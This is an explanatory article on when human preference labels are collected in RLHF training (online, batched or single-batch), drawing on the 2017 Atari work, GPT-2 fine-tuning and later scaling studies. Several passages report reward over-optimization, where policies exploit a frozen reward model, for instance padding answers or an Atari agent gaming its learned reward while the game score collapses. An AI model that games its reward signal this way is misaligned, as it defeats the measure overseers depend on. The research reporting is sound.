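# Online and batched collection of human preferences, and how labeler response time limits training

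## How training on human preferences works and where people enter it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can write down as a formula but that a person can recognize by comparing two attempts, such as the faithfulness of a summary or the helpfulness of a reply. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps: train a model that can follow requests, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model. Almost all of this runs on computers, but collecting preferences takes as long as people need to read and compare the answers. A developer therefore has to decide when to do it: once beforehand, in rounds between training runs, or continuously while the model trains.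 OpenAI and Anthropic made different choices between 2019 and 2022, in their work on GPT-2, summarization, InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant.

### From a comparison to a reward

Researchers call the model in training the policy, a reinforcement learning term for any rule that picks an action. Here the action is a piece of text. The policy receives a prompt and produces two or more answers, and a paid worker, called a labeler, picks the best one without scoring them. This judgment is called a comparison. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, which used GPT-2, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people had trouble giving consistent numerical scores, and that on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Their labelers chose among four answers at a time, which spread the effort of reading the prompt over more answers. Most later work uses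 pairs.

The comparisons train a second network, the reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number. For pairs, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here x is the prompt, y_w the answer the labeler chose, y_l the one the labeler rejected, and r the reward model's score. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the difference between the two scores into the predicted probability that a person prefers the chosen answer. If the reward model gives the chosen answer 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the difference is 1, the predicted probability is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. With the two scores swapped, the probability drops to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31, so training pushes the scores back toward the labeler's order.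 Because the loss depends only on the difference, a single score has no meaning on its own. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point after training, so that the human-written reference summaries had an average score of 0.

A reward model lets the developer score an answer without asking anyone. For summarization, Ziegler and colleagues used about 60,000 human comparisons for a training run of two million sampled answers.

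Reinforcement learning then changes the policy so that its answers score higher. The score alone would be a risky target, so the usual reward subtracts a charge for moving away from the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)]

The policy gives answer y the probability π(y|x), the starting model gave it ρ(y|x), and β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the starting model. If an answer scores 2.0 and is 50 times as likely under the policy as under the starting model, then with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × log 50, or 0.39, which leaves a reward of 1.61. An answer that scores 1.8 and whose probability has not changed keeps the full 1.8, so it has the higher reward. The average of log(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x)) over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues use the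 penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model saw in training.

The usual algorithm for raising this reward is proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). The policy writes a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and another network estimates what score to expect. PPO then makes the word choices in better-than-expected answers more probable and those in worse-than-expected answers less so. It takes several such steps on one batch before sampling the next, and no labeler takes part in this cycle. PPO also limits how far each batch can move the policy. At a typical setting, once a word choice has become 20 percent more probable than it was at sampling, PPO gains nothing by raising its probability further.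 On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without any.

### Why the timing of the labels matters

The reward model is trained on one set of outputs and then has to score another. Its scores are most accurate at the first step of reinforcement learning, when the policy is still the starting model. Every later step moves the policy toward answers that were rare or absent in the comparisons, which is called distribution shift. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give an example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If longer answers happen to be better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will then write answers that are longer than is useful. They had seen very long answers of this kind in their own experiments.

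The same work measured the damage. Because human labels were too expensive, a large reward model replaced the human labelers. It labeled 100,000 pairs, most of which were used to train smaller reward models. When a policy was trained against one of the smaller models, its score from that model went up, but its rating from the large model first rose and then fell, which is over-optimization. The KL penalty stopped the policy earlier but did not improve it at any given distance from the starting model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

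Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) argue in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that collecting more comparisons at the start is not enough to keep a reward model accurate as the policy changes. No reward model reproduces human judgment exactly, so training makes it accurate on outputs like those in its data and lets it err on others. Even with unlimited data, the reward model that best fits the starting model's outputs is generally not the best fit for a later policy's outputs. In a summarization test, again with a reward model as judge, summaries from standard training beat the reference summaries 59.6 percent of the time. Reweighting the old comparisons to resemble the current policy's outputs, and measuring the KL penalty from a more recent policy, raised that to 71.7 percent. Changing the penalty alone raised it to 67.5 percent, so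 the corrected reward model accounts for only about a third of the gain. Each figure comes from a single run.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) estimate that the improvement from reward optimization grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the allowed KL divergence. The KL divergence worth allowing therefore grows only with the logarithm of M. Their experiments ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase that only about doubles log M, from 6.4 to 12.6. The formula fitted the data closely, but a reward model supplied the labels, and the experiments reweighted or selected among sampled answers instead of training a policy. The theory also assumes that the choice of pairs does not depend on earlier labels. It therefore describes how slowly the benefit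 grows with a larger initial batch, but not how much fresh comparisons would add.

Distribution shift does not always make a reward inaccurate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked a model-based reward over 25,600 answers from a small policy as it trained on tasks with an answer key. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps. A hundred steps on checkable questions is a milder test than open-ended conversation, but the result shows that the need for fresh labels depends on the task and on how much the policy changes.

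### Three schedules for collecting comparisons

In fully online collection, people label while the reinforcement learning run is under way:

1. Labelers compare outputs of the starting model, and the developer trains a first reward model.
2. Reinforcement learning begins. Samples from the current policy go out to labelers as it proceeds.
3. The developer retrains the reward model as labels return, and the same run continues with the new scores.

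Batched collection puts the people between runs:

1. Labelers work through a large set of outputs from the policies that exist so far.
2. The developer trains a reward model on the accumulated comparisons and freezes it.
3. A policy trains against the frozen model.
4. The new policy supplies outputs for the next round.

Single-batch collection asks people once:

1. Labelers compare outputs of the starting model until the dataset is complete.
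2. The developer trains one reward model.
3. The policy trains against it to the end, with no further labels.

Batched collection can involve anywhere from two rounds to dozens. Gao and colleagues used their fitted curves to estimate how much extra rounds help. If a policy travels a total distance d from its start (the square root of the KL divergence) in k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, its final quality rises by an amount proportional to d log k. Going from one round to four would therefore improve quality as much as going from four to sixteen. Most of the benefit of fresh labels would come in the first few rounds, which favors batches over constant relabeling. This prediction assumes that every round follows the same curve, and Gao and colleagues left testing it to future work.

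### What "online" and "offline" mean in different papers

Published papers name these schedules inconsistently. Stiennon and colleagues call their alternating rounds "the offline setting". In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic call similar rounds "iterated online RLHF". They acknowledge that this use is unconventional, since they retrained a new model each time instead of continuing with the old one.

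| Work | Its word | When people label | Schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | online | throughout the run | fully online |
| Ziegler and colleagues | offline | once, on the original model's outputs | single-batch |
| Stiennon and colleagues | offline | in large batches between runs | batched |
| Bai and colleagues | online | in roughly weekly rounds | batched |
| Gao and colleagues | online | periodically, for each new reward model | batched |
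| Ackermann and colleagues | online | once, before reinforcement learning | single-batch |

Some of the confusion over these terms comes from general reinforcement learning. The thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains that an online learner keeps gathering new experience with its current policy, while "offline" and "batch" can both describe learning from an existing dataset. RLHF can fit both descriptions. The language model generates new answers at every step, which makes the training online, but the reward model that scores them may be trained on a fixed set of human comparisons, which makes the training offline too.

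The last row of the table shows the usage most likely to mislead, in which PPO against a frozen reward model counts as online because the answers are fresh, though people finished their work before the run began. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the same distinction, contrasting training on the current policy's samples with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy directly to stored comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO also has online variants, and Lambert describes one in which a reward model labels new pairs as they are generated. Other papers use "online" to include live human labeling, such as *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025), which defines online RLHF as gathering human preferences in real time on newly generated outputs. So when a paper reports that online training beats offline training, the result may concern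 fresh answers, fresh human labels or both, and only fresh human labels require training to wait for people.

The meaning of "on-policy" has loosened similarly. Strictly, it describes data generated by the policy as it stands at the current update. Lambert notes that in preference data it often means only that the outputs came from the current family of models, a standard that weekly or even monthly collection can meet.

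### Turnaround time and throughput

Labels can be slow because turnaround time is long or because throughput is low. Turnaround time is the time between sending a query to labelers and receiving a usable, quality-checked label. Throughput is the number of usable labels returned per hour or per week. Ten labelers who each need a minute per comparison produce 600 labels an hour, and a hundred produce 6,000. Even with a hundred labelers, each comparison still takes a minute to read, plus any time in the queue and in checking.

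Commercial vendors can produce many labels and still take a long time to return each one. In the typical contract Lambert describes, the vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks, and buyers must book work in high-demand areas such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead. A label that takes a minute to produce on Monday may not reach the training team until the end of the week.

Hiring more labelers shortens the wait for a single large batch. If ten labelers can finish 6,000 comparisons in ten hours, a hundred can finish them in one, and the only delay that hiring cannot remove is the time to check and deliver the last labels. Slow turnaround affects fully online collection more, because the policy either pauses until labels return or keeps training and receives labels on outputs it may no longer produce. A label's staleness is how much the policy has changed in the meantime.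 A long queue of queries keeps labelers busy and throughput high, but it increases staleness. With 1,000 queries waiting and 500 labels returning each hour, each new label is for an output the policy produced two hours earlier.

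## The 2017 game and robot experiments that made online labels seem necessary

Two years before the GPT-2 work, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and Google's DeepMind used human comparisons to train agents to play Atari video games and control simulated robots. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), they collected labels throughout training and found that agents did badly when all the labels were collected at the start.

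The policy in these experiments takes a game screen or a robot's sensor readings as input and picks a joystick move or the force on each joint. It can need thousands of hours of play to learn a game, more than anyone could watch and score. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to score the play, and people judged less than 1 percent of it.

### Three processes running side by side

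The system had three parts:

1. The policy plays, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to raise the reward model's score.
2. The system picks pairs of short clips from the policy's latest play and sends them to a labeler.
3. The reward model trains on the comparisons that have come back so far.

The three parts ran asynchronously, so none of them waited for another. If a labeler was slow, the policy kept training against a reward model that lacked the newest labels.

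Each clip lasted one to two seconds. The labeler chose the better clip of a pair, called a tie, or answered "can't tell", in which case the system discarded the pair. The reward model scored every moment of play and added up the scores over each clip. Its loss was the same as for pairs of text answers, but with the clip's total in place of the answer's score. On Atari the model trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones kept enough weight as the policy's behavior changed. By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, it had dropped the oldest 2,500.

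### How many labels people gave, and when

| | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 8 | 7 |
| Human comparisons per task | 700 | 5,500 |
| Collected before training began | a quarter | 500 |
| Labeling rate after T million frames, relative to the start | 2/(T + 2) | 5/(T + 5) |

Contractors took an average of three to five seconds per comparison, and Christiano and colleagues put the total human time at between 30 minutes and 5 hours per experiment. At that speed, 700 comparisons take 35 to 58 minutes and 5,500 take 4.6 to 7.6 hours, so 5,500 comparisons fit within 5 hours only if contractors averaged close to three seconds each.

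The labeling rate fell during training. On Atari, it had halved after 5 million frames and fallen to a tenth of its initial level after 45 million. The early labels gave the policy a usable reward from the start, and the later ones corrected the reward model as the policy reached new situations. The shape of the decline may not matter much. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) used a simulated teacher and a newer algorithm to compare falling, constant and rising rates with the same total number of labels, and found no large difference in most tasks, though all three schedules continued to collect labels during training.

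With 700 human labels, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the task's true reward. The Atari results were more mixed. On most games, a set of human labels often worked about as well as a set 40 percent smaller from a program that knew the score. Christiano and colleagues suspected that human labels were less useful partly because contractors made errors and disagreed with each other. They also suspected that the contractors' working hours made the labeling rate uneven, which could concentrate the labels in a few stages of the game. On one robot task, progress was irregular because a contractor didn't follow the usual labeling schedule. Each of these results with human labels comes from a single run.

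### What happened when all the labels came first

To find out which parts of the system mattered, Christiano and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove one component at a time. In one, they gathered all the queries in a single batch at the start of training, when the untrained policy still acted at random. A program answered the queries in place of people, always choosing the clip with the higher true reward. The Atari runs used 5,500 of these synthetic labels, or 5,000 in the single-batch version, and each curve averaged three runs. The robot runs used 700 labels, and each curve averaged five runs.

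Christiano and colleagues singled out the start-only version for its poor performance. In Pong, where two players bat a ball back and forth, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so the rally repeated the same sequence of moves indefinitely. A shortage of labels is an unlikely cause, because 3,300 synthetic labels spread over training were enough for an agent to match or nearly match one trained on Pong's real score.

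Christiano and colleagues blamed a change in the situations the policy visits as it learns, the same distribution shift that affects language models. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and the policy maximized that part. In Pong, this probably happened because an untrained player misses most balls and hardly ever scores, so its clips contain many examples of losing a point and few of winning one. A reward model trained on them can learn that missing the ball is bad without learning that getting it past the opponent is good. Once the policy returns every ball, it can't increase its predicted reward any further, and no new comparisons correct the reward model. The researchers concluded that, in general, human feedback "needs to be intertwined with RL" instead of being supplied once.

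The ablation supports a narrower claim than that, because it compared labels on a random policy's behavior with labels spread across the whole run and tested nothing in between, such as four or five large rounds. The synthetic labeler also answered immediately, so the experiment could not show how much delay the method tolerates.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers addressed the possible objection that start-only labels failed merely because random play is so uninformative. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) had agents imitate an expert player before training them on nine games with up to 6,800 comparisons. They then froze the reward model from the best run on each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch. This reward model had been trained on comparisons from the whole of a successful run, including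 its skilled play. Even so, the new agent did much worse than the original in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed, a clear case of over-optimization. The new agent was not significantly better than the original in any of the nine games.

Ibarz and colleagues found that the agent persistently exploited the reward model only when they froze the model. While labeling continued, a labeler could judge a new exploit as worse once it became common in the agent's play. This is stronger evidence for fresh labels than the Pong example, because it shows that comparisons from one good policy may not cover what the next policy learns to do. Both experiments used synthetic labels.

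### Why people could keep up

Christiano and colleagues had designed the comparisons to be quick, and labelers answered with the arrow keys. The researchers found that very short clips saved little time, because labelers first had to work out what was going on, while for longer clips the judging time grew with the length. They aimed for the shortest clips at which judging time grew this way. In the conference version of their paper, they report that cutting clips below one or two seconds did not make labeling much faster in early experiments.

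An Atari run took about a day, so 5,500 comparisons averaged about 230 an hour. A person who needs five seconds for each comparison can make 720 an hour. Demand was higher early in the run, but one labeler at a time could meet most of it. Labelers sometimes had to wait for clips. According to the contractors' instructions, the server might run out, in which case they should wait a minute and refresh the page.

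The gap between human time and machine time was just as large for tasks without a score. The researchers themselves taught a simulated robot to do backflips with about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. Meanwhile, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the policy gained about 70 hours of experience in a simulation that ran much faster than real time.

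Labeling required little instruction or checking. Contractors received a description of one or two sentences and a short guide to good and bad play, and for Atari they first played the game for five minutes. The guide asked them to pick the clip in which "better things happen", which in most games meant hitting something or not getting hit. Christiano and colleagues describe no test questions and no second labeler to confirm answers. To allow for mistakes, they assumed in the reward model's loss that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. Each label was usable as soon as someone pressed a key, so collecting it took little longer than watching the clips.

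The method may not have needed labels even this quickly. In the human-labeled runs of Ibarz and colleagues, labeling sessions were about six hours apart, and the policy took about 1.2 million steps between them. At that pace, a full run lasts about ten days and includes roughly 40 sessions, with about nine hours of labeling in total at the 750 comparisons an hour they assumed. In most games, the agents still did about as well as those with instant synthetic labels. They did clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, but Ibarz and colleagues attribute this to the labels' content. In Pong, for example, the labeler cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The runs suggest that a delay of hours is tolerable in these games, but they don't prove it because nobody varied the delay on its own.

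### A dialogue experiment in which batches worked as well

An earlier experiment with language had suggested that batches could work. Li, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop*, trained a question-answering program at Facebook's AI laboratory on a teacher's reactions to its answers. The program picked each answer from a list of candidates rather than writing its own. In most of the experiments, the teacher was simulated and the questions were about short stories or films. In the main task, the simulated teacher confirmed every correct answer in words but gave a numerical reward for only half of them. After a mistake, it supplied the right answer.

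Li and colleagues varied how many exchanges the program completed before it learned from them. For updates during a continuous run, they found performance "largely independent" of this number. They then went to the other extreme: the program answered the whole training set, trained on the reactions until it stopped improving, and only then answered the set again. On the story questions, its accuracy after each of six such rounds was as follows:

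| Learning method | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating rewarded answers | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Predicting the teacher's reply | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Predicting the reply, with balanced data | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The collapses in the second row show a hazard of large batches. Once the program answered nearly everything correctly, the next batch contained almost no negative replies, and a program trained on that batch learned to predict the same reply every time. Its bad answers then filled the following batch with corrections, and the program recovered. Giving the different kinds of reply equal weight in training removed the swings.

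Li and colleagues preferred batches because, with real people, it is easier to have one fixed version of the program answer thousands of questions than to keep many copies synchronized while each learns from its own conversation. In their test, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, wrote reactions to 10,000 answers. The best method raised accuracy from 0.33 to about 0.44. The test had only one round, so the evidence that batched and continuous training perform alike comes entirely from the simulator.

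Li and colleagues' results are consistent with the Atari findings. In the table's first row, one batch from an untrained program gave 74 percent accuracy and further rounds raised it to 98 percent, so fresh feedback helped there too. Christiano and colleagues had asked whether labeling can stop after the start, while Li and colleagues asked how often the program must update if labeling continues. Li and colleagues' method also favored batches more than Christiano and colleagues' did, because the imitating program learned only from rewards the teacher had given and had no reward model scoring unfamiliar answers that it could exploit.

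### What the results implied for text

Three of the 2017 researchers, Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, also worked on the GPT-2 project, which again collected labels during training. In their paper on that project, Ziegler and colleagues write that they "initially believed online data collection would be crucial".

Frozen reward models had failed in some games even after thousands of comparisons, so it was reasonable to expect that some fresh labels would be needed.

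The size of the problem was much harder to predict for text. The Pong agent began with random moves, and by the end of training its play looked nothing like that. GPT-2 could already write fluent sentences before anyone compared its outputs, and the KL penalty would keep it close to that starting point, so labels on its first outputs might stay useful for much longer. The earlier work also didn't settle how often to collect new labels. No one had compared continuous labeling with a few large rounds in a system that trained a policy against a reward model, and the only evidence that rounds were enough came from a program that chose among listed answers.

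The labelers' speed was also specific to the games. A contractor could judge two clips in under five seconds, and a wrong answer was usually a careless mistake. Someone comparing summaries has to read the original text and every summary, and may need to weigh an omission in one against an error in another. The Atari runs gave no estimate of how long such a judgment takes or how much checking it needs before a reward model can safely train on it.

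## The 2019 GPT-2 system that collected labels during training

The GPT-2 project applied the 2017 arrangement to text, with people labeling while the policy trained. Ziegler and colleagues trained the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on four tasks. In two style tasks, the model continued a book excerpt, either in a positive and happy tone ("sentiment") or with vivid physical detail ("descriptiveness"). In two summarization tasks, it summarized Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset or news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. On every task, the researchers also trained a model on a single batch of labels, so they tested the timing of labels with real people, whereas the Atari ablation had used a program.

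### What the labelers chose between

Each query contained a prompt and four outputs. The training system sent it through an automated interface to Scale AI, a data-labeling company, and received the number of the output a labeler picked. Summarization queries required far more reading than style queries. A style query had an excerpt of at most 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and four continuations of at most 24 tokens each, for a total of at most 160. A summarization query could contain a 500-token article and four 75-token summaries, for a total of 800.

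The reward model scores all four outputs, and its loss extends the one for pairs:

loss = −log [e^r(x, y_b) / (e^r(x, y_0) + e^r(x, y_1) + e^r(x, y_2) + e^r(x, y_3))]

Here y_b is the output the labeler picked. If it scores 1.5 and the other three outputs score 0.5 each, the predicted probability of the labeler's choice is 0.48, compared with 0.25 for a random guess, and the loss is 0.74.

Ziegler and colleagues built the reward model from a copy of the starting language model, with a new final layer that outputs a score. They kept it separate from the policy, although they had tried several times to train one network for both tasks. The policy had two million episodes to learn from, while the reward model had at most 60,000 labels. A shared network would have needed many passes over those few labels to keep performing well at both tasks, and it would have overfitted to them.

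### The label schedule and the pause rule

An episode is one prompt and one output from the policy, and the main training runs had two million of them. PPO processed the episodes in batches of 512 for summarization and 1,024 for style, so a summarization run had about 3,900 batches. A formula set how many labels the system needed before it could begin episode n:

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀)(1 − (1 − n/2,000,000)²)

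N is the total number of labels for the run, and N₀ is the number collected before reinforcement learning begins. Because of the squared term, the number of labels required rises quickly at first and slowly near the end, much as it did in the 2017 experiments. Single-batch collection is the case where N₀ equals N.

Before each episode, the system compared the number of labels received with l(n) and paused training if there were too few. It also sent out more queries whenever the total sent so far fell below l(n) + 1,000, which was meant to keep at least 1,000 queries waiting for labelers. Slow labeling could therefore stop the run, whereas the Atari policy had continued training with an older reward model when labelers were slow.

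The system trained the reward model once before the first episode and 19 more times during the run, at equal steps of l(n). Each time, it trained a new reward model from a copy of the starting language model, making one pass through all the labels collected so far. A new reward model could have scored everything higher or lower than the last one, so Ziegler and colleagues rescaled each one's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's outputs.

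They do not give N₀ for their runs. Setting it to zero keeps the arithmetic simple, though a real run needs some labels for its first reward model. With N at 60,000, the schedule for a summarization run is then:

| Point in the run | Labels due | Labels due per batch of 512 | Batches covered by 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 31 | 33 |
| One quarter | 26,250 | 23 | 43 |
| Halfway | 45,000 | 15 | 65 |
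| Three quarters | 56,250 | 8 | 130 |

The labeling rate starts at 0.06 labels per episode and falls linearly to zero, so three quarters of the labels are due by the halfway point.

To measure agreement, the system sent 5 percent of queries to five labelers each, and the reported totals include the repeats. At that rate, the 60,000 labels cover about 50,000 different queries. The totals also include queries used to track progress, which combined two outputs from the starting model with two from the current policy. The reward model could train on these as well, so its training data included some direct comparisons between old and new behavior.

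### How fresh the labels were

If labelers work just fast enough to prevent a pause, about 1,000 queries are outstanding at a time. At the opening rate of 31 labels per batch, the policy trains on about 33 more batches before a new query's label comes back. PPO made four updates on each batch, so the policy that produced the query is about 130 updates old when the label arrives.

Quicker labelers would have shortened the lag, and slower ones would have triggered the pause. As long as labels come back in roughly the order they were requested, the two rules limit the lag to about 33 batches in this early stretch, less than 1 percent of the run. The lag can grow later because fewer labels are due per batch. But Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), which examines the code OpenAI released, reports that the policy updates shrink toward zero over a run. A late batch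 therefore tends to change the policy less than an early one.

A returned label also had no effect until the next retraining. Retraining was scheduled in twenty equal steps of 3,000 labels, so the first came about 99 batches into the run. An early label could therefore wait three times as long to be used as it had taken to come back from labeling. The last retraining came at 57,000 labels, after 78 percent of the episodes. For the remaining 22 percent, the policy trained against a fixed reward model while the last 3,000 labels came in. This share does not depend on N₀.

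The labelers' turnaround time was fairly well matched to the speed of training. OpenAI's project summary, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), puts the usual wait for a label at about 30 minutes. Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* (2019) describes experiments that ran over a few days and needed about 5,000 labels an hour. If a summarization run took three days, it got through 54 batches an hour, and 33 batches took 36 minutes, so a half-hour turnaround would just have avoided a pause. In a two-day run, 33 batches would have taken 24 minutes, and training would have had to pause for labels during the early part. The limit was turnaround time rather than throughput, because even the early part of the two-day run needed only about 2,500 labels an hour. Ziegler and colleagues do not report how often their runs paused.

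The style runs reached good results with only 5,000 labels, so the queue was a larger share of each run. With N₀ again at zero, such a run starts at about five labels per batch of 1,024, and a queue of 1,000 covers about 195 batches, a tenth of the whole run. If these runs followed the same rules, their "online" labels were much staler than those for summarization.

### Online against single-batch results

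Ziegler and colleagues compared pairs of finished models by having three labelers judge the outputs for each of 1,024 test prompts and taking the majority decision. Both models in each row below were trained with the same number of labels.

| Task | Labels per model | Online preferred | Single-batch preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptiveness | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
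| TL;DR | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

The timing of the labels made no visible difference on the style tasks, but the online model did better on both summarization datasets. The paper gives two figures for how often labelers preferred the online model on TL;DR, 71 percent in its introduction and 64 percent in its table of human evaluations, and does not explain the difference. The 64 percent figure is the better one to use because it appears beside the other comparisons, and the paper describes how those were made.

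With 1,024 prompts, the random choice of articles shifts the result by only about three percentage points either way. Training adds more uncertainty, because two runs with identical settings can produce models of different quality. Ziegler and colleagues ran each condition only once because repeating runs with human labelers was expensive. Their other summarization results suggest how large this effect could be. On TL;DR, the online model with 60,000 labels lost 40 to 60 to an online model with only 30,000, and on CNN/Daily Mail it lost 47 to 53 to one with 15,000. Extra labels should not make a model worse. If chance can produce a 60–40 result in the wrong direction, a single 64–36 result is weak evidence, though it helps that two datasets agree.

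The researchers also scored the summaries with ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written reference. The average of three ROUGE scores for each model was:

| Model | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| Online, 15,000 labels | 10.1 | 29.6 |
| Online, 30,000 labels | 11.0 | 27.0 |
| Online, 60,000 labels | 11.2 | 28.7 |
| Single-batch, 60,000 labels | 11.1 | 25.6 |

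At 60,000 labels, online collection leads by about 3 points on CNN/Daily Mail and by almost nothing on TL;DR. Ziegler and colleagues warn that the gap may be "largely noise", again because they lacked the resources for several runs. The online models' scores on CNN/Daily Mail support the warning, since they differ by 2.6 points and the model with the fewest labels scores highest.

OpenAI's summary of the project is more definite, stating that summarization needed online collection and that the single-batch strategy "performed poorly". Yet labelers preferred the single-batch model's summary for more than a third of the articles. Online collection probably helped on summarization, but the results are too noisy to estimate how much.

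Later work has done little to check this comparison. OpenAI released code only for single-batch training. Hugging Face used it to closely reproduce the learning curves of the style tasks, with substitutes for datasets that had been partly lost, but could not use it to rerun the online system. The general idea that online collection helps has more support. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) matched single-batch training on 200,000 simulated labels with fewer than 20,000 collected online, although their method also chose queries more cleverly.

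Because the team expected to need online collection, Scale AI labeled the single-batch data under the same demand for fast answers as the online data. This made the 2019 comparison fairer, since both models learned from labels of similar quality and the difference between them reflects when the labels were collected more than how carefully they were made. It also made the comparison less informative, because single-batch labels don't need to be returned within half an hour. The single-batch models might have done better if there had been days to check the labels, but the experiment cannot show by how much.

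### Why style could do without fresh labels

Ziegler and colleagues suggest that online and batched collection may have tied on the style tasks because those tasks need so little data. Models trained on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 labels performed about the same, and results worsened only below 5,000. For sentiment, they cite *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017), which found that a language model trained only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews had developed a single unit that tracked whether the text was positive or negative. With a handful of labeled examples, a simple classifier built on the model matched strong systems trained on full datasets. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that the classifier needed 30 to 100 times fewer labels.

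If GPT-2 had a similar internal measure of sentiment, the reward model inherited it and only had to learn from the labels that people wanted more of it. Such a reward model should keep working as the policy changes, because what makes a sentence cheerful stays much the same throughout training. This explanation is plausible for sentiment but less well supported for descriptiveness, which the 2017 work did not study.

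The style policies also had less room to move away from the data used to train a reward model at the start. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted the KL penalty during training to keep the divergence near 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when it is calculated with natural logarithms), and each continuation was only 24 tokens long.

A preliminary test gives some evidence that 5,000 labels were too few for the reward model to learn everything about sentiment. The researchers replaced the labelers with a program that always picked the continuation a sentiment classifier scored highest. A smaller GPT-2 needed 20,000 to 60,000 queries to do nearly as well as a model trained directly on the classifier's score. The human evaluations may have been too coarse to detect such differences. If so, either online or single-batch training could have a small advantage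 even though the two tied.

Summarization differed in both respects. A good summary has to be accurate, cover the important points and make sense on its own, and the reward model can only judge accuracy by comparing the summary with its source. The researchers checked 30 of the starting model's summaries from each dataset and found only 6 accurate in each set. If the four summaries in a query were right or wrong independently, 41 percent of queries contained no accurate summary, and the labeler's choice in those queries could not reward accuracy. Pong had a similar problem, because an untrained player's clips hardly ever showed a point being won.

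The policy also ended up writing very differently from the starting model. OpenAI found that 92 percent of the sentences in the starting model's summaries on CNN/Daily Mail, and 96 percent on TL;DR, did not appear in the source text. For the online model with 60,000 labels, the figures were 2.5 and 29 percent. The online model had learned to copy whole sentences, which usually kept its summaries true. On CNN/Daily Mail 29 of 30 were accurate, and on TL;DR 26 of 30 were. The starting model produced few copied summaries for a reward model to learn from, but in the online run labelers compared such summaries as soon as the policy began to produce them.

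This fits what Ziegler and colleagues noticed when they read the single-batch model's TL;DR summaries, which were often inaccurate. It does not show that labels had to arrive continuously. A second large batch, collected once the policy had started to copy, would have contained many of the same comparisons, but the researchers tested only a single batch and continuous collection.

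## Why the GPT-2 team gave up labeling during training

Online labeling had produced the better summarizers, but by the end of the project Ziegler and colleagues planned to stop using it. Their reasons were that the software was complicated, machine learning faults were hard to trace, and label quality was hard to control. They did not list waiting for labelers as a problem. Labels came back in half an hour, which was roughly fast enough to keep up with the policy as it trained, but the effort to keep the turnaround that short lowered label quality.

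### Three jobs that could only run together

In the online system, labeling, reward model training and reinforcement learning depended on one another. Ziegler and colleagues found this distributed system much more complicated than three separate programs. The complexity slowed development, and a bug in any one job broke the whole run.

If a bug attaches some labels to the wrong outputs, the next reward model learns from those labels, the policy trains against that reward model, and labelers then receive queries from the damaged policy. By the time someone notices bad summaries, all three jobs have produced bad results, and it is hard to tell from the summaries where the fault began.

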